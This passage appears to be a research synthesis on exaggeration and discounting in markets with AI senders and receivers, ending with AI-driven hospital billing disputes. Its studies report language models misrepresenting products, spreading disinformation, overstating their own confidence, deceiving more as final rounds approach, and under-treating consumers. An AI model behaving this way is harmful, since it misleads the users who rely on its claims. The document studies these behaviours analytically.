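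If the checker caught most misstatements, then misstatements cannot explain much of the gain in sales. The checker flagged misstatements in 2.6% of Llama's pitches after text feedback. Even if each of those pitches had won all its votes instead of half, they would have added only 0.026 × 50 = 1.3 percentage points to the win rate. The actual margin was 5.9 points, so most of it must have come from other changes in the writing. A seller might then remove the false claims without losing much of the advantage. A stricter measure of exaggeration could change this conclusion, since phrases such as "high-quality materials" may persuade buyers without counting as misrepresentation.

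El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a biography. The trained models again won more often, mostly by larger margins than before. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average and populist rhetoric by 19%. The tendency to misstate facts depended partly on the audience, since disinformation in the elections task did not change on average and increased on social media in only one of the four combinations of model and method.

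### Real audiences

El and Zou tested whether the trained pitches would also persuade people by showing 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 participants. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. The statistical test treated all the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. The participants also could not check the descriptions and did not use the products afterward. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognize and penalize invented facts.

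A study of political conversations gives stronger evidence that persuasion and accuracy can conflict. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This supports El and Zou's general finding with evidence from human audiences, though the models were not competing with each other and the people did not adapt over repeated conversations.

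Companies already train deployed models on audience responses. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. Meta used about 7 million pairs of earlier ads that differed only in wording to train a second model to predict what people would click on. It then trained the first model to write text that the second predicted would get clicks. In a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers in 2024, the click rate was 6.7% higher than with a model that had only imitated selected ads.

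That is one-sided adaptation in a commercial product, but not evidence of exaggeration. The study mainly measured clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and variations, none of which would show whether the text had become less accurate. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to publish. The model was trained once on past results, so the test did not show what happens when a model keeps learning from its own ads.

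### What a fixed audience cannot show

The two experiments make a reasonable case that rewarding a sender for winning over a trusting audience pushes the sender to exaggerate. The effect appeared in most of the models, under both ways of adapting, and often despite instructions to stay truthful. But drift in an arms race also depends on how the audience responds, and the audience in these experiments could not respond.

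The loop gain is a × b, where a is the extra exaggeration caused by one more unit of discounting, and b is the extra discounting caused by one more unit of exaggeration. A fixed audience has b = 0, so the gain is zero whatever the sender does. The value of a is unknown because the researchers never varied how much the audience discounted.

Suppose a contractor needs 20 days for a job but promises 15. The client notices that jobs run five days late and starts adding five days to every estimate. The contractor now has to promise 10 days to be treated as if it had promised 15, and the client learns to add ten. Each correction by the client leads the contractor to exaggerate by another five days, and an honest contractor who promises 20 days is soon treated as needing 30.

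A different client might stop hiring contractors who finish late, and the same contractor would then do better by promising 20 days. A warranty could have a similar effect by making a false claim expensive. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers can offer warranties. An experiment that ended before either client reacted would give the same results for both clients.

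Replacing the fixed audience with a simulated one that learns would help only if the simulation reacted as people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on customer-service tasks. On a scale of similarity to human behaviour and judgments, people scored 92.7 compared with each other. GPT-4o, the client in the bidding experiment, scored 71.2, and GPT-4o-mini, which played El and Zou's audience, scored 72.1. Simulated users were generally too cooperative, gave overly favourable ratings, and tended to change course after an error without objecting.

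A simulated user can also object as often as people do on average, yet fail to object more when it has more reason to. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), one GPT-based simulator changed its behaviour far less than real users did when an assistant challenged their opinions, although other simulators came closer. A simulated buyer with the same weakness would give too low an estimate of b.

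Buyer agents do not always learn to be more sceptical. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained bargaining agents for both roles together, and the sellers became less honest while the buyers became slightly more trusting.

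## Markets in which AI buyers and sellers both learn

The senders in the bidding and advertising experiments faced an audience that never changed. If buyers learn too, they can respond to exaggeration by discounting what sellers tell them, and sellers can then exaggerate more. Biologists and economists developed theories of this exchange long before anyone could test them on AI agents. Researchers have since simulated markets with language models on both sides, but few simulations let sellers' honesty and buyers' trust affect each other.

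### Manipulation, sales resistance and lemons

In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins extended their account of arms races to animal communication. They treated a signal as an attempt to manipulate the receiver, and argued that receivers evolve "sales resistance" in return. If signaller and receiver have opposed interests, signals should become loud, repetitive and exaggerated, because modest ones stop working. Signals between animals with shared interests should instead become quieter and take less effort to produce.

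Sales resistance can also drive honest sellers out of a market, as the economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 with the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half are "lemons" worth $4,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $7,000. If the owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they withdraw, and buyers then offer no more than $4,000.

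Exaggeration can persist even when it fools nobody, which economists call signal-jamming. In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, managers work extra hard so that their results make them look more talented. Employers expect this and discount the results when they judge talent. They would apply the same discount to a manager who stopped, who would then look worse than the others, so everyone keeps up the extra effort.

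### An illustration of exaggeration and discounting

In this example with invented numbers, a seller offers a new item every round, each with a true quality of 70 out of 100. The buyer learns the true quality after the purchase and subtracts the gap between the claimed and true quality from the seller's next claim. The seller always exaggerates by 5 more than the buyer's last discount, which starts at zero.

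| Round | Seller's claim | Buyer's discount | Buyer's belief | Belief if an honest seller claims 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 70 |
| 2 | 80 | 5 | 75 | 65 |
| 3 | 85 | 10 | 75 | 60 |
| 4 | 90 | 15 | 75 | 55 |

The claims rise every round, but the buyer's belief stays at 75. If the buyer applies the same discount to every seller, by round 4 it undervalues an honest seller's item by 15 points, as the last column shows.

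Each extra point of discount leads to one more point of exaggeration, which leads to one more point of discount, so the loop gain is exactly 1. The seller's additional 5 points therefore raise the claims by the same amount each round, whereas the booksellers' prices multiplied. A buyer who anticipated the seller's next move could discount by 5 points more in each round and correctly believe 70. The claims would rise just as fast, and the honest seller would do even worse.

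Suppose that exaggeration now has a cost, such as refunds to disappointed customers. If d is the buyer's last discount, the seller chooses its exaggeration e to minimize

(e − d − 5)² + k e²

where k sets the cost. The best choice is e = (d + 5) / (1 + k), so the loop gain falls to 1 / (1 + k), which is below 1 for any positive k. With k = 1, the claims run 72.5, 73.75 and 74.4 and approach 75, while the buyer's belief approaches 70. At that point the buyer is right and the seller still exaggerates by 5, as in signal-jamming. An honest seller would be believed to offer 65. The final exaggeration is 5 / k, so a small cost stops the runaway but may leave claims far from the truth. With k = 0.25, the seller ends up claiming 90.

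A ceiling on claims, by contrast, can hide differences in value. If no claim can exceed 100, the original seller reaches the limit in round 6, when it exaggerates by 30. It would then also claim 100 for an item worth 80 or 95, so a claim of 100 tells the buyer only that the item is worth at least 70.

### An agent that reports its own confidence

An AI agent that offers to do a task is in the seller's position when it tells the user how likely it is to succeed. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analysed an agent that earns a fee whenever the user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The user can instead do the task with certain success but more effort. If success is worth r, the user's own effort costs e and the fee is c, delegating pays when the probability of success exceeds

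1 − (e − c) / r

With r = $100, e = $40 and c = $10, the threshold is 70%.

Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed every report, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation for honesty.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. They calculated that this behaviour would destroy 68% of the gains from delegation. A user who discounted the reports better could recover only about 20 percentage points of that loss. The other 48 or so came from information that the reports no longer contained.

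The user in this study was a formula that updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so there was no second AI. Distrust can also last in this model because the user sees how the agent performs only after delegating to it, so an agent that the user no longer hires cannot show that it has become reliable.

### A simulated market with warranties

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes TruthMarketTwin, an online market in which GPT-4o runs ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. All the agents remember earlier rounds. Sellers decide what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and buyers see the true quality only after paying. Buyers then rate the sellers, and everyone sees the ratings after a delay.

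The platform fixes the prices. A high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4.

| Listing | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, advertised honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, advertised honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, advertised as high | $6 | −$4 |
| The same lie under warranty, after a successful challenge | −$2 | $3 |

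A seller earns $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality and $4 by selling a high-quality product honestly. The incentive to lie is larger than that difference suggests, because the seller can also make more low-quality products. It can spend $18 a round on production, which pays for nine low-quality products or four high-quality ones. Nine lies earn $54, and four honest high-quality sales earn $16.

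In half of the main experiment, sellers could attach a warranty to a listing by placing $8 in escrow. A buyer who received low quality instead of high could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the $8. If buyers challenge a share p of the false claims under warranty, each lie earns 6 − 8p on average. Lying is worse than honest high quality when

6 − 8p < 4, or p > 1/4

so it stops paying once buyers challenge more than 25% of false claims. This compares profits per product. Per dollar of production cost, a lie earns (6 − 8p) / 2 and an honest high-quality product earns 4 / 4, which raises the threshold to 50% for a seller that spends its whole budget, provided the escrow does not come out of that budget too. Buyers should pass either threshold easily, because each successful challenge earns them $7 after the fee.

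| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality products sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell from 13% of the total to 3%, and both sides earned more. Each column averages only five runs, and the number of false sales varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 21.5 and 9.4. The drop is still about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

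The reason for the drop is less clear. Warranties were optional, and buyers bought every product in every condition, with or without a warranty. A purely profit-maximizing seller would therefore have gone on lying without offering a warranty and earned the full $6. This suggests that GPT-4o was responding partly to the description of the warranty system in its instructions. GPT-4o also lied much less than a profit-maximizing seller when there were only ratings, since such a seller would have lied about every product.

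Because every product sold, sellers never lost a customer over a bad rating. The buyers had a memory, but their distrust could affect sellers' income only through warranty challenges. If buyers had refused products they expected to be fakes, the theory predicts that markets without warranties would have reached Akerlof's outcome. Buyers would reject everything advertised as high quality, and sellers would switch to honestly advertised low-quality products at $1 each.

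The sellers did respond to how many rounds were left. In the market with ratings only, they wrote much more about deception in their reasoning in rounds 8 to 10, when a bad rating had little time left to matter. In each round, the researchers also asked sellers what they would do if it were the last, and every seller chose low quality.

Warranties had less effect when sellers read a message about a price war at the start. In those runs, buyers received an average of 8.0 fakes with warranties and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the message was about higher platform fees or an urgent debt, warranties reduced the average to 0 and 1.0 respectively. The researchers suggest that warranties are weakest when competition squeezes profit margins. But prices on the platform were fixed, so there was no real price war and margins did not change. In all of these runs,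 sellers could also talk to each other, which they couldn't do in the main experiment. This may be why fakes were much rarer than in that experiment, even without warranties.

### Fraudulent car dealers and sceptical buyers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market closer to Akerlof's, in which buyers could refuse to buy. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models, traded for 50 rounds. One operator controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. When buyers' votes pushed the reputation of one of these sellers below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the operator replaced that seller with a new identity that started at 0.8.

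Fake sellers took less than 5% of the revenue when they were three of the twelve sellers, and 10 to 17% when they were nine, depending on which model played the buyers. The number of bids fell from about 10 a round to 6. Karten and colleagues attribute the drop to buyers passing on suspicious listings, but there were also only three honest sellers instead of nine, so buyers had fewer good cars to bid on.

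A "Skeptical Guardian" prompt then instructed buyers to compare each price with the usual range for the claimed quality, consider the seller's reputation, and pass if nothing looked like good value. With six fake sellers, this cut the fakes' share of revenue by about 30% without much change in the number of purchases. Buyers went from heavy losses to almost breaking even.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to be a sceptical buyer. The share of fake sellers it detected rose from 88% to 92%, even as training exposed it to more of them. But its rate of buying from honest sellers stayed between 17 and 33%, so honest sellers also lost sales because of its caution.

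Adaptation in this market was mostly one-sided. The buyers could see their last ten purchases and adjust. The operator's strategy was always to sell poor cars under false descriptions. It changed identities but did not exaggerate more when buyers grew suspicious. Each result comes from three runs, and Karten and colleagues note that they did not test the trained buyer against opponents that keep adapting.

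### Consumers that watch the price

In some markets the buyer can't judge the product even after paying. A car owner may not know whether a repair was necessary, and a patient may not know whether a cheaper treatment would have worked. Erlei and Meub simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four consumers.

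Each consumer has a big or a small problem with equal probability. The expert can provide a treatment that costs it 6 and solves either problem, or one that costs it 2 and solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer. Without regulation, an expert can give everyone the cheap treatment and charge the higher of its two prices. A consumer who expects this has an even chance of getting the problem solved, so an offer at price p is worth 5 − p on average. Staying out of the market is worth 1.6, so with whole-number prices the consumer should accept only if p is 3 or less.

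In 16-round markets with experts told to maximize their own payoff, prices fell over the first few rounds, and from round 4 most consumers bought. They paid about 4 on average, more than a consumer who expected fraud should accept. Throughout the market, the experts chose the cheap treatment for almost every big problem. A treatment could fail only if the expert had provided too little, but consumers kept coming back as long as the price looked low.

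Both sides adapted, but only over price. Experts cut their prices, and consumers responded by entering the market. The consumers did not punish fraud, so the experts had no reason to reduce it or hide it better.

Letting consumers recognize individual experts had no consistent effect. When the experts were self-interested, consumers who could recognize them earned $55 per market, compared with $160 for those who could not. Consumers would have earned $102 by staying out for all 16 rounds, so only those who could recognize self-interested experts lost by taking part. When the experts had no stated objective, consumers who could recognize them earned more ($184 compared with $103). Self-interested experts under-treated nearly everyone at similar prices whether or not consumers could recognize them, so the lower earnings in that case are hard to attribute to reputation.

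When consumers could not recognize big problems, AI experts without instructions to be fair or generous under-treated almost 100% of them, compared with 73% for human experts in an earlier experiment. However, a price war led the AI experts to charge less than the human experts, which partly compensated consumers for the fraud. The AI experts' customers earned more on average than the human experts' customers. When Erlei and Meub told the AI experts to care about fairness, under-treatment fell to about 2%. In single-round markets, every consumer took part when a rule obliged experts to solve the problem.

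### Why more scepticism is not a cure

Making overly trusting AI buyers more suspicious does harm whenever the other party is telling the truth. Two tests by Anthropic show opposite mistakes. The first, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), examined whether Claude models notice a liar. A listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The listener had no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what the other scouts said. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models on the route task fell to 62%, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

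In Anthropic's other test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. Facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one member favoured the right one. To succeed, members had to share what only they knew, and the others had to believe them over the apparent consensus. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

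An agent that becomes more suspicious of every unusual report will catch more lying scouts, but will also dismiss more colleagues who know something important. Anthropic therefore argues that making an agent more or less sceptical overall cannot correct both mistakes. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at both by better judging whom to trust in each case.

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) measured more directly what models lose by distrusting advice. Six models navigated websites, chose among online offers or selected a software fix, with or without advice from another model. The adviser knew the right answer and was either helpful or malicious. The models succeeded about 71% of the time without advice, 91% with good advice and about 31% with bad advice.

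The models could tell good advice from bad when asked, but they didn't use these judgments when they chose what to do. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions recommended by malicious advisers at −0.47 on average and those recommended by helpful ones at 0.54.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning that advice might be manipulative. The other, a "vigilance harness", prompted the model separately for what the adviser recommended, how good that action was, and what the model would do without advice. The harness then followed the adviser only if it estimated the adviser's usefulness to be greater than the model's own ability.

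| Intervention | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

The harness brought performance close to the 71% that models achieved without advice. It protected them from bad advisers largely by making them ignore good ones too. Its formula helps explain why. In a task with a single decision, if the estimate of the adviser's usefulness starts at 0.5, an action with a positive rating v raises it to 0.5 + 0.25v². A model whose own ability is 0.7 would then follow the advice only if v exceeds 0.89, well above the average rating of helpful advice.

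The value of either remedy therefore depends on how common bad advice is. If a share q of advisers are malicious, the harness changes the success rate by 36.4q − 17.2(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q is above 32%. For the warning, the threshold is 46%. In a market where most sellers are honest, either remedy could leave buyers worse off.

A platform can make the same mistake with its ratings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studied a simulated platform that sees customers' complaints but not the truth about products. If it lowers every seller's rating in proportion to complaints, an honest seller's rating settles near

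1 − c × f / ρ

where c is the severity of the penalty, f is the rate of mistaken complaints and ρ is the speed at which ratings recover. With c = 1, f = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, an honest seller ends up at 0.75, or 3.75 stars out of 5. Yang and colleagues instead penalize only complaints above the level that honest sellers normally receive. This works only if the platform can estimate that level, which becomes harder as dishonest sellers become more common.

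### Whether exaggeration and discounting escalate together

None of these studies shows that exaggeration and discounting increase each other. The evidence that either one increases the other is weak, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

Language models do not seem to lie more often to customers who trust them less. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) varied the initial trust of simulated customers. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, the lying rate stayed near 38% at all three levels of trust. Lies to more trusting customers were more likely to succeed and less likely to be detected. The study did not measure how much the models exaggerated, and the customers followed a fixed policy.

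Distrust can even make sellers more honest if it reduces their sales. In a study by Yang and colleagues, merchants invented product features in 63 to 80% of listings despite instructions to be honest. They invented far fewer when complaints lowered their ratings and sales, provided that a prompt after each fall in rating reminded them to reconsider what might have caused it. The buyers were formulas, so only the merchants adapted.

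Repeated play doesn't reliably increase deception either. *When Agents Lie* (2026) followed three models through ten rounds of six games in which players could break their stated commitments. The rate of broken commitments mostly stayed level or fell. In the Weakest Link game, it fell from 72% to 10% for Llama and from 57% to 11% for GPT. It rose only for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must make a sacrifice for everyone's benefit, going from 10% to between 33 and 38% by round 4. All the players could learn from earlier rounds, but the trend may reflect the wording of the prompts instead.

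Buyers may also recognize a dishonest partner without acting on it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents in repeated negotiations identified a hidden adversary within a few games, but without further guidance, this knowledge did not significantly improve their results.

The bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues come closest to the full loop, because training changed both the buyer and the seller. But the buyers became slightly more trusting instead of developing sales resistance. Training favoured sellers and reduced total gains from trade. Every deal in this game shares out the full available gain, so the loss must have come from negotiations that ended without a deal.

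Their tests of untrained models suggest why buyers might not learn to discount sellers' claims. When only the seller knew both parties' price limits, it often misled the buyer, but the buyer still captured 58 to 70% of the gain. Buyers opened with low offers and sellers conceded, so the misleading messages did little harm. Training a buyer only on its profits would do little to make it distrust claims that don't reduce those profits.

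## Hospital billing tools and insurers' review tools

American hospitals use AI to find diagnoses that raise the price of a patient's stay, and health insurers use it to find diagnoses on those bills that they can refuse to pay for. Nearly all the figures on this use of AI come from organizations with a financial interest, and they cover hospitals' billing far better than insurers' reviews.

### How a list of diagnoses becomes a price

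An American hospital usually receives a fixed price for an inpatient stay, based on the type of case. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) describe this system in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, a study for Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses data for the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers. Each stay falls into a diagnosis-related group, which depends mainly on the patient's illness and any operation. Many groups have tiers, and secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the main reason for admission) can move a stay into a tier that pays more. The higher price is meant to cover the extra care that patients with complications usually need.

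The *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, divides major bowel operations into three groups. Group 331 is for patients without complications, 330 is for those with a complication or another significant illness, and 329 is for those with a major complication or other major illness. Suppose an insurer pays $20,000 for group 331, $30,000 for 330 and $50,000 for 329. One secondary diagnosis can then add $10,000 to the bill, but a second of the same severity adds nothing. The hospital therefore gains most by searching the charts of patients who are one diagnosis short of a higher-paying group, and the insurer saves most by challenging stays whose group depends on a single diagnosis.

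### What each side's tools do

Hospital employees called coders have traditionally read charts, test results and notes to decide which diagnoses to bill. Ambient listening tools now turn conversations between doctors and patients into notes, which adds detail to the record. Coding tools then scan the notes and test results and suggest further diagnoses. According to Wennberg and colleagues, one vendor claims its listening tool earns hospitals an extra $13,000 per clinician each year, and another advertises a five-to-one return on its coding tool. They also cite an autumn 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital organizations, in which 60% were testing or using ambient listening and 45% were testing or using autonomous coding.

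Some insurers use automated rules for downcoding, or paying for a less complex case than the hospital billed. The American Hospital Association objects in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that these rules cut payments without any review of the medical record. Gale, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, reports that insurers are concentrating on "discordant care", where claims show more complex diagnoses but no increase in the matching treatments.

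Luke Chalker of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association told CNBC that its member companies use AI in claims review, but that a qualified clinician always reviews clinical denials (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Chalker and the hospitals may both be right, because an insurer can reduce what it pays for a stay without denying that the patient needed the care.

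### One claim and its appeal

Suppose a patient has a planned bowel operation, and a blood test the next day shows a moderate fall in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. The surgeon orders a second test but no transfusion. At the prices above, the claim might go as follows.

| Step | What happens | Price of the stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surgeon's notes list no complication | $20,000 |
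| 2 | The hospital's coding tool finds the blood test and asks the surgeon whether the patient had anaemia from blood loss | $20,000 |
| 3 | The surgeon adds the diagnosis, and the hospital bills group 330 | $30,000 |
| 4 | The insurer's tool finds anaemia without a transfusion, and the insurer pays for group 331 | $20,000 |
| 5 | The hospital appeals, citing both blood tests | $20,000 |
| 6 | The insurer's reviewer accepts the diagnosis, or rejects it | $30,000 or $20,000 |

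The patient received the same care at every price. Under the official coding guidelines, a hospital may report a secondary condition that its staff evaluated or monitored, even if they did not treat it. The hospital can therefore follow the rules, and the insurer can still reasonably complain that the condition required almost no extra work.

Software that makes such disputes cheaper also makes them more common, even if neither side reacts to the other's tools. An appeal is worth filing when the chance of winning, multiplied by the amount in dispute, exceeds the cost of the appeal. If a hospital wins half its appeals and each one takes $400 of staff time, it should appeal only when more than $800 is at stake. If software can draft the appeal for $20, that threshold falls to $40. The same reasoning applies to an insurer deciding which bills to check. A rise in diagnoses, downcoding and appeals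 could therefore be due simply to all three becoming cheaper.

### The Blue Cross analysis

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a federation of 31 independent insurers that cover more than 100 million people. On 24 September 2026 it published an analysis of its members' inpatient claims. The analysis's main estimate is that more complex billing added $942 million to the insurers' costs over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, 2026). That is less than $10 per person covered. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million, or 69% of the total. The share of stays that hospitals billed as complex rose from 37% to 40% (The News International, *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, 2026).

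The association found that, among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33% between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025. Hospitals also recorded more anaemia but gave no more blood transfusions, a common treatment for it. The association argues that sicker patients would have received more treatment. It adds that a single laboratory value can suggest some of these diagnoses, which makes them easy for AI tools to find.

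Wennberg and colleagues described the method of comparison in March 2026, in the research that the September analysis extends. They calculated what recent stays would have cost if the proportion of complex cases had remained at its earlier level, and subtracted this from the actual cost. With the invented bowel-surgery prices, 1,000 stays would cost $23.7 million if 37% were in group 330 and the rest in group 331. If 40% were in group 330, they would cost $24.0 million, so the estimate of added spending would be $300,000.

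This removes the effect of rising prices, but it counts the entire change in the mix of cases as added spending from coding. If some patients really were sicker, the $300,000 includes the cost of their complications. The total therefore does not measure how much of the increase was unjustified. The argument that some of it was unjustified depends on the comparison with treatment.

The link to AI is weaker still. The association notes that complex billing grew as more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools, but a billing claim does not show whether software or a person first suggested a diagnosis. Chalker told CNBC that several factors contribute and that AI tools are "playing a role".

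### Anaemia after childbirth

The March study gives more detail on diagnosis and treatment. Wennberg and colleagues compared hospitals where the share of maternity patients diagnosed with anaemia from blood loss had grown by at least 30% with hospitals where it had grown less or fallen.

| Maternity admissions | Anaemia diagnosis, second quarter of 2022 | First quarter of 2025 | Transfusion, second quarter of 2022 | First quarter of 2025 |
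|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with large growth in anaemia | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

In the first group, anaemia diagnoses tripled while transfusions rose by half from a low base, though Wennberg and colleagues call the transfusion rates relatively flat. These hospitals also started with about half the others' rate of anaemia diagnoses, so some of them may have been missing real cases. Catching up with the other hospitals would account for 4.2 points of their 8.3-point increase, but it would not explain why they went on to record 50% more cases than the others.

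One Blue Cross insurer then checked patients' charts at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in complex billing in the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity patients with this diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5%. The insurer's obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for anaemia after childbirth. This is the most direct evidence of exaggeration in either study, because a doctor compared the diagnosis with the patient's record. But the insurer chose an extreme case and used its own reviewer, so the result is weak evidence about hospitals in general.

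A jump of this kind can happen without AI. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that some hospitals' documentation specialists do not review maternity cases, and those who do often record this type of anaemia, especially after caesareans. A hospital that began such reviews would suddenly report many more cases of the anaemia, whether people or software did the reviewing.

The timing of the growth also does not show how much AI contributed. In the tenth of hospitals where complex billing grew most, the share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8% in the second quarter of 2022 to 50.3% in the first quarter of 2023. Wennberg and colleagues place that period before significant use of AI. The share then rose by 5.8 percentage points over the next year and 3.7 points the year after, so growth did not steadily accelerate as AI tools spread. Wennberg and colleagues also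 cite research that found similar trends between 2012 and 2019, when people did most of the coding.

PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* places the increase in anaemia diagnoses at hospitals that had publicly disclosed their use of AI. But the study sorted hospitals by how much their coding had grown. A stronger test would compare each hospital's bills before and after it installed a tool with those of hospitals that had not yet installed one, much as economists did with pricing software at German petrol stations.

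### Sicker patients and missed diagnoses

The American Hospital Association told CNBC that the September analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess the tools, and that patients are older and have more complex illnesses. Its fact sheet, published a month earlier, also cites changes in the coding guidelines and a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in hospitals' case-mix index, which it calls a standard measure of how sick patients are. However, the index is an average of the payment weights of the diagnosis groups that hospitals bill under, so more aggressive coding would raise it even if patients' health stayed the same.

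The association argues more convincingly that many simpler procedures have moved out of inpatient wards, leaving hospitals with a more complex mix of patients. If 370 of 1,000 stays are complex and 75 of the simple ones move to outpatient clinics, the complex share rises from 37% to 40% without a change in anyone's diagnosis. That matches the whole increase in the Blue Cross data, although nobody has shown that this many patients moved. Such a shift would not explain why anaemia diagnoses rose among bowel-surgery patients while transfusions did not, since sicker patients should have more of both.

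Companies that sell the tools say instead that the software corrects years of under-documentation and that any fault lies in the billing system, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). An expert from the hospital side gave a similar explanation for the March results to HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers. Razia Hashmi, a vice president of the Blue Cross association, also allows for "an element of correct coding" but considers technology-enabled upcoding, or billing for a more severe case than the patient had, more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

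It is harder to decide whether a bill exaggerates than whether a diagnosis is true. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals had previously missed, but that some have no influence on the patient's care. A hospital that bills a higher tier claims that the patient has a certain condition and, in effect, that the stay belongs with others that need more care. In the bowel-surgery example, the patient may have had the condition without needing more care. At the hospital system that the insurer audited, even the diagnosis was wrong in most of the anaemia claims. Better records would justify a higher payment only where hospitals had been treating complications without billing for them.

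### Evidence about insurers

Hospitals have not published a comparable estimate of what insurers' tools cost them. The American Hospital Association says that insurers often reverse downcoding on appeal, but its fact sheet gives no figures for how many claims insurers downcode, how many of those decisions hospitals appeal, or how many appeals succeed. A reversal rate alone would not show how often insurers downcode wrongly, because hospitals presumably appeal the cases they expect to win. If hospitals appealed a tenth of the reductions and won 80% of those appeals, they would have shown that 8% of all reductions were wrong, but the reductions they didn't appeal could include many more errors or very few.

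Each side says the other is winning. In *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, Emerson (2026) contrasts the hospitals' complaints with the $942 million estimate. In *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*, Olsen (2026) reports that nearly 70% of insurers surveyed by the consultancy PwC ranked hospitals' and doctors' AI documentation and coding tools among the top three forces raising commercial costs. Both sides could be losing, if the extra payments and the extra paperwork each cost more than the tools save. But both also have a reason to say they are losing, since their complaints could influence regulators.

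The Peterson Health Technology Institute, an independent evaluator of medical technology, has examined AI in billing and in prior authorization, the approval that insurers require before some treatments. Its director, Caroline Pearson, discussed the subject on a podcast in July 2026. KFF's summary of the episode, *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026), describes hospitals using AI to capture revenue and insurers using it to review and deny claims. It leaves open whether this lowers national spending or only speeds up the dispute over who pays.

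### Whether each side responds to the other

Arms-race drift would require insurers to challenge more bills because hospitals add diagnoses, and hospitals to add diagnoses because insurers challenge more bills. Reasonable evidence supports the first response. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association says in its March press release, *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher*, that it and its members use data to identify upcoding and set expectations for hospitals that use AI. The American Hospital Association says that some insurers have used accusations of upcoding to reduce payments. The two sides disagree about whether the accusations are fair, but both describe insurers reacting to how hospitals code.

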